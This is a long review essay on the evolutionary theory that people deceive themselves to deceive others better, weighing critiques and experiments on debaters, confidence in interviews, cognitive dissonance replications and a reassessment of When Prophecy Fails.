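The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thinks people are able to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A shipowner who has forgotten the warnings about his hull is more comfortable, but he may also be more convincing, because he can say yes without hesitating when an emigrant asks whether the ship is safe. Self-deception needs explaining because an animal that misjudges its surroundings should usually do worse than one that sees them accurately.

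Trivers first made the argument in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that if animals often deceive each other, natural selection should favour those that can spot deception. That should favour deceivers who are unconscious of some of their own motives, because they won't give themselves away by showing that they know they are deceiving. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) says the sentence might have the "highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences".

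Trivers developed the idea in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), suggesting that people deceive others better if they overrate themselves, believe false accounts of their own intentions and hold theories of society that favour them. He also proposed other sources of self-deception. For example, parents and children have partly different genetic interests, so selection might have strengthened the parents' voice in the child's mind to the parents' advantage. Van Leeuwen replies in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* that this describes a person in conflict with himself, not one who deceives himself.

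### What a liar has to worry about

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) give the fullest version of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that deliberate liars give themselves away by being nervous, stiffening as they try to hide their nerves, or visibly thinking hard. Lying also takes mental effort, since a liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story. And people punish the liars they catch. Someone who believes the falsehood has nothing to hide or keep track of, and if others discover that it's false, he can honestly say he was mistaken.

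There is some evidence that liars give themselves away. In a 2003 review, the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were more tense and told less compelling stories, but many of the supposed signs had little or no connection with lying. The signs were stronger when people badly wanted to be believed and when they were lying about something they had done wrong, the cases that matter most to the theory.

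The mental effort of lying must vary a great deal. A shipowner who says only that his ship is sound has nothing to invent, but one who answers an inspector's questions for a month has to keep his story consistent. Self-deception may take effort too, if Bach is right that a self-deceiver has to keep pushing the truth out of mind.

As for punishment, von Hippel and Trivers cite a bargaining experiment by Boles, Croson and Murnighan. People were more likely to reject an offer from a partner whose earlier lies had been exposed than a similar offer from an honest partner. So exposed liars are punished, but the experiment doesn't show that self-deceivers are punished less. People are usually more lenient about a mistake than about a lie, but Clifford condemned his shipowner even though he accepted that the man was sincere.

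### How often people catch a lie

If people rarely catch liars, self-deception gives liars little advantage for natural selection to favour. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers give no evidence that people are good at detecting lies, and that existing research contradicts them. In 2006 Charles Bond and DePaulo combined results from 24,483 people who had judged, without training or equipment, whether somebody was lying. These people were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

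These figures give a rough idea of how much self-deception could help someone deceive others. If a person who believes a falsehood looks just like someone telling the truth, listeners will disbelieve him 39% of the time instead of 47%, so 8 more listeners in every 100 will believe him. Self-deception can't explain why the liars in these experiments did so well, because most of them were lying on instruction and knew it.

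Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies. The judges in these studies are usually strangers to the speaker, have little at stake and can't ask questions. For most of human history, people presumably lied mainly to relatives and neighbours, who knew how the liar normally behaved and had good reason to care about being deceived.

This is plausible, and the part about stakes has some support. In a 2004 study by Samantha Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull, police officers who watched real interviews with suspects correctly judged about 65% of the lies and a similar share of the truths. At that rate, a sincere speaker would convince about 30 more listeners in every 100 than a liar would. But the officers didn't know the suspects, so the study can't show that familiarity helps.

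When Hee Sun Park and her colleagues asked 202 students to recall a time they discovered a lie, most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie was told. They had rarely relied on how the liar behaved while lying. Believing one's own story doesn't stop a witness from exposing it, though it might still lessen the punishment.

### Whether the truth has to be stored somewhere

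Pinker accepts that self-deception could have evolved to fool other people. But he counts something as self-deception only if a person has both an accurate and an inaccurate record of the same fact, and the part of the mind with the accurate record controls what the other part learns. An inaccurate thermostat has only one record, so it is wrong but does not deceive itself. In an experiment by Epley and Whitchurch, people tended to pick out a flattering version of their own face as the real one. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that their brains also held an accurate version.

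Von Hippel and Trivers think the mind can keep two records, and they suggest that a person's conscious memories and attitudes may differ from his unconscious ones. But in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), which answers their critics without making any major change to the theory, they deny that self-deception always requires a second record, because people can also deceive themselves by gathering information in a biased way. A shipowner who stops asking about his ship after the first good report may never learn that it is rotten, and he will reassure the emigrants just as well as one who learned the truth and hid it from himself.

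They are right about persuasion, since listeners can respond only to what a speaker shows. But in Pinker's account, the second record also keeps the person as a whole from losing touch with reality. If nothing in the shipowner's mind registers the rot, he may well sail on the ship himself. The mind probably registers the truth in some cases and not in others, since larger payments seemed to bring out a hidden truth in Zimmermann's experiment but not in Engelmann's.

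### Whether a sincere speaker deceives anyone

Vrij points out that people who believe their own stories are not lying. Živanović (2021), in *Troubles with the Evolutionary Theory of Self-Deception*, goes further and argues that self-deceivers cannot, by definition, deceive others about a falsehood they believe. If so, the purpose of self-deception cannot be to deceive others.

Vrij's point is correct, but it does little to weaken the theory. Von Hippel and Trivers need it to be true, because they expect people to punish self-deceivers less precisely because they were not lying. Živanović's argument depends on whether deception requires the deceiver to know the truth. Krstić's hognose snake has no such knowledge when it plays dead, and *Defining Deception* likewise holds that intentions are needed to define lying but not deception. Its example is fish that bite at small, wriggling objects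 because such things have usually been food, which is why an angler's lure works. People similarly trust those who seem sincere because sincere people are usually right, and a self-deceived shipowner exploits that trust whether he means to or not.

Someone who reserves the word "deceive" for speakers who know the truth can restate the theory as the claim that natural selection preserved self-deception because it *misinformed* other people to the speaker's advantage.

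### The price of believing one's own story

Van Leeuwen has a more damaging objection. An early human who knows there is food by the river might tell someone who asks that there is none, hoping to keep it all. If he also convinces himself, he won't go back for the food, and he ends up with less than if he had told the truth and shared it. To be useful, his self-deception would have to end soon after the conversation, but self-deception usually lasts longer than that.

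A simple calculation shows when believing a falsehood would pay better than lying about it. Let *V* be the value of being believed and *g* the increase in the chance of being believed that comes from sincerity. Let *S* be the mental effort and punishment that the believer avoids, and *C* the expected cost of acting on the false belief. Self-deception pays better when

*gV* + *S* > *C*.

If *g* is 0.08, as in the laboratory figures, a speaker who stands to gain £100 from a falsehood would benefit from believing it as long as the belief cost him less than £8 plus whatever he saved in effort and punishment. At the police officers' rate of 0.30, the limit would be £30 plus those savings. The man by the river would not benefit at either rate, because his false belief loses him all the food.

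In a review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, Kurzban (2012) describes two animals competing for a resource. If one overestimates its own strength, the other may come to overestimate it too and back away. Kurzban calls this "belief copying". The overconfident animal loses nothing if its rival retreats, but it could lose a great deal if the rival stays to fight.

Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, simulated contests of this kind in what they describe as the first model designed to investigate Trivers's proposal. One animal holds a resource and another decides whether to challenge for it. Each animal misjudges its own strength by an amount *k* and misrepresents it to rivals by an amount *s*, and for this it pays

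*a* × |*k* − *s*| + *b* × *s*².

The part multiplied by *a* is the penalty for conscious deception, which grows with the gap between what the animal believes and what it displays. The part multiplied by *b* is the penalty for the display itself, which stops exaggeration from growing without limit.

When conscious deception was costly, *k* and *s* generally evolved closer together as the resource became more valuable relative to the cost of a fight and as animals became worse at judging each other's strength. When the resource was valuable enough and the animals judged poorly enough, they believed roughly what they displayed. But conscious deceivers could still persist if the resource was very valuable and animals judged their rivals accurately. The simulation shows that Trivers's conclusion can follow from his premises. It isn't evidence that lying is costly for real people, because Ramírez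 and Marshall built that cost into the simulation.

Funkhouser (2017), in *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?*, argues that Trivers's theory covers only some cases and offers formulas for working out which state of belief would serve a person best, given how false beliefs affect both the believer and others. A person can be completely deluded, but he can also be conflicted, professing the falsehood while the truth still influences him. Conflict would suit the man by the river well if he could sincerely deny that there was any food and still wander back there at dusk. But it should also make him somewhat less convincing than a man with no doubts.

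### Self-deception without an audience

Van Leeuwen thinks that natural selection never favoured self-deception for its own sake. He calls it a spandrel, after the tapering spaces that appear between rounded arches when a builder puts a dome on top of them. The spaces are an unavoidable by-product of the arches and the dome. Self-deception is likewise a by-product of several traits that are each useful and that together make it possible. People avoid discomfort, attend to some evidence more than the rest, don't readily give up central beliefs, prefer simple theories, and know that being confident of an outcome sometimes helps bring it about.

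Many everyday cases fit this better than they fit Trivers's theory. Van Leeuwen's example is a quarterback who plays badly when nervous, so he convinces himself that his coach won't be angry if he fails. He doesn't want to persuade anyone else, and might even prefer his friends to expect the coach's anger, because then they would pity him. Self-deceivers are also often the only people they fool. Van Leeuwen cites a study by MacDonald and Ross in which students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did.

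He also argues that if early humans had varied much in how they deceived others, those who could lie well while knowing the truth would have done better than those who had to fool themselves first. This assumes that the knowing liars could deceive others equally well without any added disadvantage, which von Hippel and Trivers deny.

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may instead have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly, even if no one else is fooled. Pinker objects to such theories because a person could get the same benefit without the false belief. Suppose a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth attempting, but someone attempts things only when he thinks the chance is above 50%. He could delude himself that the chance is 70%, but it would be better to keep the true figure and lower his threshold to 30%, because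 a false figure will mislead him in every other decision that depends on it. Pinker compares the delusion to making a thermometer read too high to stop oneself from dressing too warmly, and then leaving one's plants out to freeze because of the false reading.

This is a strong objection when people can change how they decide. But the procrastinator in Bénabou and Tirole's model can't just resolve to be more persistent, so extra confidence might be the best help. In a simpler version of Ramírez and Marshall's simulation, where animals didn't deceive their rivals, those defending a resource also did best with a biased view of their own strength if they judged their rivals' strength poorly. Whether they did better by overrating or underrating themselves depended on how much the resource was worth compared with the harm from a fight. A better rule for interpreting unreliable impressions would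 presumably have worked as well.

Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, suggests that people may deceive others better by not caring about the truth. A shipowner who has never wondered whether his ship is sound has no guilty knowledge to reveal and no false belief to maintain. *Protesting too much*, another commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, suggests that people deceive themselves because they want to see themselves as moral, and that deceiving others without guilt is a side benefit.

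### What would tell the theories apart

All these theories allow that the shipowner might deceive himself. They differ over what would make him do it more, or do it differently.

| Theory | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Self-deception helps people deceive others (von Hippel and Trivers) | People deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade, especially someone likely to catch and punish a lie |
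| It is a by-product (Van Leeuwen) | It appears wherever strong wishes affect attention, even where it is useless, and having someone to persuade makes no difference in itself |
| It is useful in itself (Egan) | Self-deceivers do better than they otherwise would, even if nobody else ever learns what they believe |
| The best state of belief depends on costs (Funkhouser) | People are fully deluded where a false belief is cheap to act on, and conflicted where it is expensive |
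| Indifference deceives better (Dunning) | The most persuasive people have no settled view, and their private beliefs do not move towards what they say |

Van Leeuwen allows that self-deception might have begun as a by-product and then survived because it was useful, though he doubts it. Evidence that self-deception harms people today would not settle whether it evolved because it was useful. Kurzban discusses the Air Florida jet that crashed in 1982 after its pilot underestimated the danger of ice on the wings. The pilot had nobody to fool, so the case doesn't support Trivers's theory, and Kurzban doubts that it was self-deception. But he thinks that a readiness to believe falsehoods could have evolved because it made people persuasive, and that it may do serious harm in modern conditions.

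The theory's prediction about persuasion is the easiest to test. Researchers can give people a reason to convince somebody, then pay them to say privately what they think is true. Several researchers have done this with debaters and other advocates.

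## Experiments on advocates who come to believe their own case

Trivers is right only if people who have to persuade somebody come to believe what they are about to say, and believing it makes them more persuasive. Either could be true without the other. A shipowner might come to trust his ship while selling passages on it, yet sell no more than a competent liar would. Or sincere owners might outsell liars, even if having tickets to sell never makes an owner sincere.

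Self-persuasion is psychologists' term for coming to believe a position by arguing for it. It is easier to test for than whether believing a position makes people more persuasive, because people who are good at something tend to be both more confident and more convincing. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have to change what people believe without changing anything else about them.

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) asked 73 first-year students at two London universities to predict their own next grade and those of the others in their tutorial group, most of whom they had only just met. Students who rated themselves highly also got high ratings from the group, whatever grade they went on to receive. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, and slightly higher six weeks later. But if a student had spoken fluently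 in the tutorial, both the student and the listeners had some reason to expect a good grade. They could all have made the same mistake without the student's self-belief influencing anyone else.

### Paid to like Mark

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) looked for both effects in one experiment. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people wrote a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, for a bonus that depended on how well it worked. Some had to make him likeable, some had to make him unlikeable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they had formed. They learned about Mark from short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some participants saw him return a wallet and recycle before they saw him punch a friend and catcall, while others saw the unpleasant videos first.

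People paid to make Mark likeable stopped watching sooner if the pleasant videos came first. They also ended up with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People paid to make him look bad showed the opposite pattern.

This is good evidence that a persuader's pay affects what he looks at. The evidence that his belief persuaded readers is weaker, because someone who has watched Mark return a wallet can also describe the incident, and that anecdote may have won the readers over. Stopping early could also have been sensible preparation, since a person hired to praise Mark wouldn't use the punch in his argument. Participants who stopped before the punch had no unwelcome fact about Mark to hide from themselves. They knew only that they had left some videos unwatched, which is closer to wilful ignorance than to holding two opposite beliefs.

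### An interview after an intelligence test

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the two claims in separate stages. In Munich, 288 people spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of pattern puzzles, and the researchers ranked each person within an anonymous group of four. Half the participants, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 in short face-to-face interviews by convincing others that they had placed in the top two of their group. The other half were not told about any interviews.

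Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having come in the top two. The researchers paid for these estimates much as Mobius and colleagues did in their IQ experiment, so that honesty gave the best chance of winning a €3 prize. Contestants' estimates averaged 62.0%, and the other participants' averaged 57.8%. Half of all participants were in the top two, so the correct average was 50% and both groups were overconfident. The prospect of an interview added 4.2 percentage points.

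That difference was barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant without one participant in the uninformed group who estimated 5%. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes the result much more credible.

The payment for accuracy gave contestants only a weak incentive to report their real beliefs, though. If the rule draws its comparison probabilities evenly, a person who overstates their real belief by a fraction *d* loses *d*²/2 of the prize on average. Overstating by 4 percentage points would cost 0.0008 × €3, or about a quarter of a cent. Contestants could have reported a figure they didn't quite believe at almost no cost, perhaps to get used to it before the interview. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs that people wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter, feel less guilty about lying, or enjoy a pleasant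 belief, and found none. The effect was stronger among participants who thought confidence would help in the interviews.

To test whether confidence itself helped, the researchers varied it at random. Each contestant saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn, which held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for those in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two, but a quarter of the contestants could expect a misleading colour. Two contestants who had done equally well could thus differ in confidence through luck alone.

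The uninformed participants now became "employers", and each interviewed four contestants. Each contestant stated, in one sentence, a percentage chance of having come in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study their face and posture. Employers then estimated each contestant's chances and could win €10 for accuracy.

In the main version of the interviews, contestants who had drawn a black ball received estimates 5.7 points higher than equally successful contestants who had drawn a red one. Each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect fell only to 0.29 points when the researchers controlled for the percentage the contestant had stated aloud, so employers were apparently also responding to something in the contestants' manner.

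If the prospect of an interview adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each of those points raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, self-deception raises the estimate by about 1.3 points out of 100. That is a small advantage, though it might occasionally decide who gets the €15. *Why don't people lie more* also reports a small advantage, with viewers believing true videos 56% of the time and false ones 52% of the time.

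Contestants who drew a black ball had been given a reason to be more confident, even when it was misleading, so they were not deceiving themselves. The interviews show that sincere confidence persuades. That confidence produced by a wish would work as well is a further inference, but it seems safe, since an employer can't see where a contestant's confidence came from.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting liars. The results suggest that these employers ignored confidence and recognised real ability, but very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so it is hard to separate the effects of confidence and ability.

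### Choosing which answers to check

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their score for money. The other half made the estimate first. Those who estimated after writing the essay put their scores 0.65 questions higher than the other group did, although the two groups had scored almost the same. Because the essay came before the estimate, this may be an effect of having argued rather than of expecting to argue.

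Here the people who had written essays arguing for themselves estimated their scores more accurately. They underestimated them by 0.6 questions, compared with 1.4 for the others. A motive to persuade can evidently raise confidence without making it excessive, although both groups overestimated how they ranked against other people, the essay writers by more.

Some participants could choose ten of their answers to check. Those preparing to write an essay picked questions of which they had got 80% right, almost exactly their score on the whole test. Those preparing to be accurate sought out their likely mistakes, and had got only 67% of their chosen questions right. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, however, the essay writers favoured questions they had got right, scoring 12 percentage points higher on them than on the test as a whole.

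The evidence that the extra confidence persuaded reviewers is weaker. Among participants who could choose their feedback, the effect was statistically significant in the laboratory and in the two samples combined, but not online. The calculation is also valid only if writing the essay first affected reviewers solely by making the writer more confident. That is doubtful, because a person who has just seen eight correct answers out of ten can mention them. In the published abstract, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence on persuasiveness "suggestive", which seems right.

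### Debaters given a side by chance

Belief in a cause differs from confidence in one's own ability. An advocate can be wrong about a policy or a client without having a flattering opinion of himself, just as Clifford's shipowner was wrong about his ship's hull. Competitive debating is a better test of belief in a cause, because the organisers assign sides at random and debaters know that the assignment is no evidence of who is right.

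In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and argued for about an hour. Before and after arguing, they estimated the probability that a factual statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw the Schengen Area as mainly a disadvantage for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

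Before anyone knew the motions, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. The table shows how far apart their answers were later.

| Gap between the two sides | After preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in useful facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in their side, online tournaments (percentage points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Charity choice (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

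Fifteen minutes of preparation shifted debaters' beliefs about statistics slightly. The two sides differed by 7.2 points, so the average debater moved by about 3.6. The charity gap between the two sides was too small to distinguish from chance until after the debate.

An hour of hearing the other side did not reverse the effect, and none of the changes between the columns was statistically significant. The debaters had listened, since they could name more opposing arguments afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). Debating also narrowed the political differences in what they believed. Before the debate, debaters whose politics suited the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The gap between the assigned sides may have survived because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned side, whatever their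 politics.

At the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day. Nobody followed the debaters for longer, and the other experiments measured beliefs within a single session, so it is unknown whether advocates still hold the belief a month after they stop arguing for it.

The tournament judges knew about the bias. When asked to predict the online debaters' answers, they expected a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, compared with an actual gap of 7.8, and they were almost exactly right about confidence. Most of the debaters presumably had some idea of the bias too. The more experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts, but just as much in their confidence. Self-persuasion can evidently work on people whose whole community expects it, which is further evidence against the strong form of the dynamic paradox.

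### Motive or lopsided preparation

Debaters' beliefs may have shifted even if they had no wish to believe their own side. Because their task was to argue one side, they came up with nearly one more argument for it than for the other. If they treated the arguments they had thought of as a fair sample, they would lean towards their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance in number explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The rest might come from a wish to believe or from the quality of the arguments.

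The title of Arechar's *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025) is logically right, because a debater who overrates a disputed statistic by a few points has not clearly resisted strong contrary evidence. To show that the purpose of self-persuasion is to persuade others, researchers would need to compare people who write arguments for an audience with people who write the same arguments for nobody. If both groups' beliefs shift equally, self-persuasion looks like a by-product of arguing, much as Van Leeuwen would expect.

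Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the gap, which counts against large, deliberate misreporting. It does not show that the debaters sincerely believed their answers, because this rule, too, barely penalizes small distortions. Overstating one's real belief by *d* reduces the chance of winning by *d*², so a debater who overstated by 3.5 percentage points lost only about six cents on average, even at the higher stakes.

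### Replications, and whether believers win

The debaters shifted about a fifth as much as people in the earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Some of the laboratory figures are probably too high. In an experiment by Linda Babcock and others, people negotiating over a mock lawsuit disagreed more about a fair settlement if they knew which side they were on while reading the case. A replication found an effect about half as large.

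Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the debating data and confirmed the main results. But when they compared debaters' answers with the ones they had given earlier, those arguing for a motion had moved 9.3 points towards it, while those arguing against it had not moved significantly. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead compared both sides with the judges and concluded that they shifted equally. The judges knew the motions, whereas the debaters gave their earlier answers before hearing them. Hearing a motion may make people a little more favourable to it, which would hide a shift among those arguing against it.

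Related findings have held up less well. Rafael Di Tella and others had reported that people think badly of a partner when this gives them an excuse to be selfish. Verrina (2025) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and found, if anything, the opposite. Participants in that experiment didn't have to argue a case, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on any single study of convenient beliefs.

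Schwardmann and colleagues compared the debaters' beliefs with the scores that judges gave their speeches, which decide who wins. Debaters scored very slightly higher when they were randomly assigned the side that suited their existing beliefs about the facts. So did those whose beliefs agreed with their side after preparation. None of these associations was statistically significant by the usual standard, and Brunetti and colleagues could not recompute them because the scores would identify individual debaters and are not public. Belief in a cause may help an advocate, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from the Munich interviews that confidence helps. Skilled debaters are also practised at sounding convinced, so they may gain less from conviction than a nervous student would.

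### When others discover the overconfidence

Confidence can also help people outside a laboratory. Scientific American describes research that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability tended to become more popular, but overrating their intelligence brought no such benefit. The psychologist Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence helps in the long run, because it may backfire.

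How others respond to overconfidence depends largely on how people express it. *This Examined Life* discusses experiments in which overconfident people seemed more capable and gained higher status through a relaxed manner and a factual tone of voice, not through bold claims that others could easily refute. In experiments published in 2019, Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues had people judge potential advisers and collaborators before and after learning how well those candidates had actually performed. Overconfident candidates made a good impression at first. After learning about their performance, people thought less of those who had expressed overconfidence in words than of those who had been cautious, but largely forgave those who had shown it only in their manner.

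If a shipowner sells passages every month and explicitly assures emigrants that his hull is sound, one wreck could lose him more customers than his sincerity won. The employers in Munich met each contestant for a few seconds and could not punish anyone later, so those interviews measured the benefits of confidence but not its penalties.

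## Justifying past actions after failed prophecies and sunk costs

Once a shipowner has sent out a rotten ship, he can't call it back, but he can still convince himself that it is sound. He has a new motive to do so, because if the ship is unsound, he has risked hundreds of lives to save the price of an overhaul.

The psychologist Leon Festinger built a general theory on this idea in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). He argued that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs or acts are inconsistent, and that they reduce it by changing one of them. Nobody can undo an act, so people usually change a belief. The pressure to change it should be greater after an act that involved sacrifice or shame, and smaller if the person has a good excuse. A shipowner whose bank forced him to sail can blame the bank and go on thinking the ship unsafe, but if he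 chose freely, he has to think better of the ship or worse of himself.

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of tedious work and then paid them to tell the next participant that it was fun. Students who got $20 rated their enjoyment of the work at −0.05 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who got $1 rated it at 1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for a small lie, but that students who had lied for $1 could feel better only by deciding that the work hadn't been so bad.

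People can feel this discomfort only if they notice the conflict, so the theory implies that they at least suspect the unwelcome truth at the start.

### Five minutes in favour of higher fees

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom of choice instead of their pay. They asked students to write essays against their own opinions, and expected that those who freely agreed to write would change their minds more than those who were following instructions. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their test on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and an implausibly large effect.

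Most of the students had given their opinion of a rise in tuition fees at least a week earlier, and few liked it. In the laboratory they read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise, though two laboratories used a different unpopular policy. One group got instructions to write arguments in favour. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and gave them a consent form to sign. The third group also got the reminder, but their task was to suggest topics for future committees, which conflicted with nobody's opinions. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

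| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the first survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with reminder | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, no reminder | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral topic, with reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Arguing for the policy did shift opinions. Both groups that did so moved about half a point further towards it than the group with the neutral topic, though on average they still firmly opposed it.

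The students who argued for the policy also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have changed their minds. In the group that got the reminder, those who felt worse while writing ended up less favourable to the policy. This evidence isn't decisive, because students rated their feelings after giving their opinions, and changing an opinion may already have relieved the discomfort.

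Self-persuasion, which seems to affect debaters, could explain the shift without any discomfort. So could Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their own opinions partly from what they have just done. Neither theory predicts that the students would feel conflicted, but even if they did, the conflict may not be why they changed their minds.

Some defenders of the theory think the experiment never took away anyone's freedom. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even students who got no reminder rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt. Among students who had argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported a lot of choice moved towards it.

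Replying for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) cited nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, yet whose authors interpreted the results as supporting the theory. They also noted that the reanalysis compares people who may differ in other ways. A student who hates the idea of higher fees might feel more pressured by the task and be harder to persuade.

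The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, or that a short unrelated task before the essay might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the pandemic should then also have removed the difference between arguing for the policy and writing about something neutral. They added that if a few minutes of another task can prevent dissonance, then dissonance must be rare in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with some task.

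The older evidence is weaker than its quantity suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 experiments of this kind, and the median number of people per condition, excluding their own experiments, was 13.5. A researcher would need about 86 per condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Nobody had preregistered any of the earlier experiments.

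Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory. Arguing for higher fees for five minutes requires little sacrifice and isn't very shameful, whereas people who have given up their careers for a belief have far more to justify. For decades, the most famous evidence about such people came from a small group near Chicago.

### The flood that did not come

Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter told the group's story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets were writing messages through her hand. According to the messages, a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. One of her main followers, the doctor Charles Laughead, lost his job at Michigan State University's health centre for promoting her teachings. The three psychologists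 and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

On 20 December the followers removed all metal from their clothes and waited at Martin's house. No saucers came at any of the predicted times. Early the next morning Martin received a message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now telephoned the newspapers, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited for the saucers again. The psychologists concluded that the failure had made committed believers more eager to win converts, because every convert would reassure them that they had been right.

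In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and 1950s UFO magazines. He argues that its central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had been recruiting for months. The psychologists wrote that Laughead's first letter announcing the flood had apparently never appeared in print, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a sequel in the October issue. Martin complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

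The book also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists presented this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the first missed rescue, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this to illustrate how hard the group was trying to win converts.

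The believers' enthusiasm didn't last either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting. Within days one young follower admitted that the younger people felt let down, and the group soon broke up. Martin went on to teach for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy, or of the message explaining its failure, in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings.

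The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. When no saucer came, he mocked her first attempt to explain it and walked out, and she despaired. He came back and announced that his doubts had vanished. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and started writing the message that had supposedly saved the group's faith. Another observer invented a prophetic dream about a flood and faked messages from space. According to *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a Debrief article about Kelly's research, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

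### "I can't afford to doubt"

Outside, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead admitted that he had struggled with doubts in recent months. Then he spoke about everything he had given up and said, "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt."

The speech is remarkable testimony about self-deception because one of Laughead's reasons for believing is how much he would lose if he were wrong. He also said that he wouldn't doubt even if they had to tell the press the next day that they had been wrong. He could evidently imagine the prophecy failing, and he seems to have had some idea of why he was refusing to consider it. This was the closest he came to stating his doubts, and he did so when he had the most to lose from them. But he may have sounded more certain than he felt, because he was speaking to a man he took for a spiritual authority,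 who had just begged him for reassurance.

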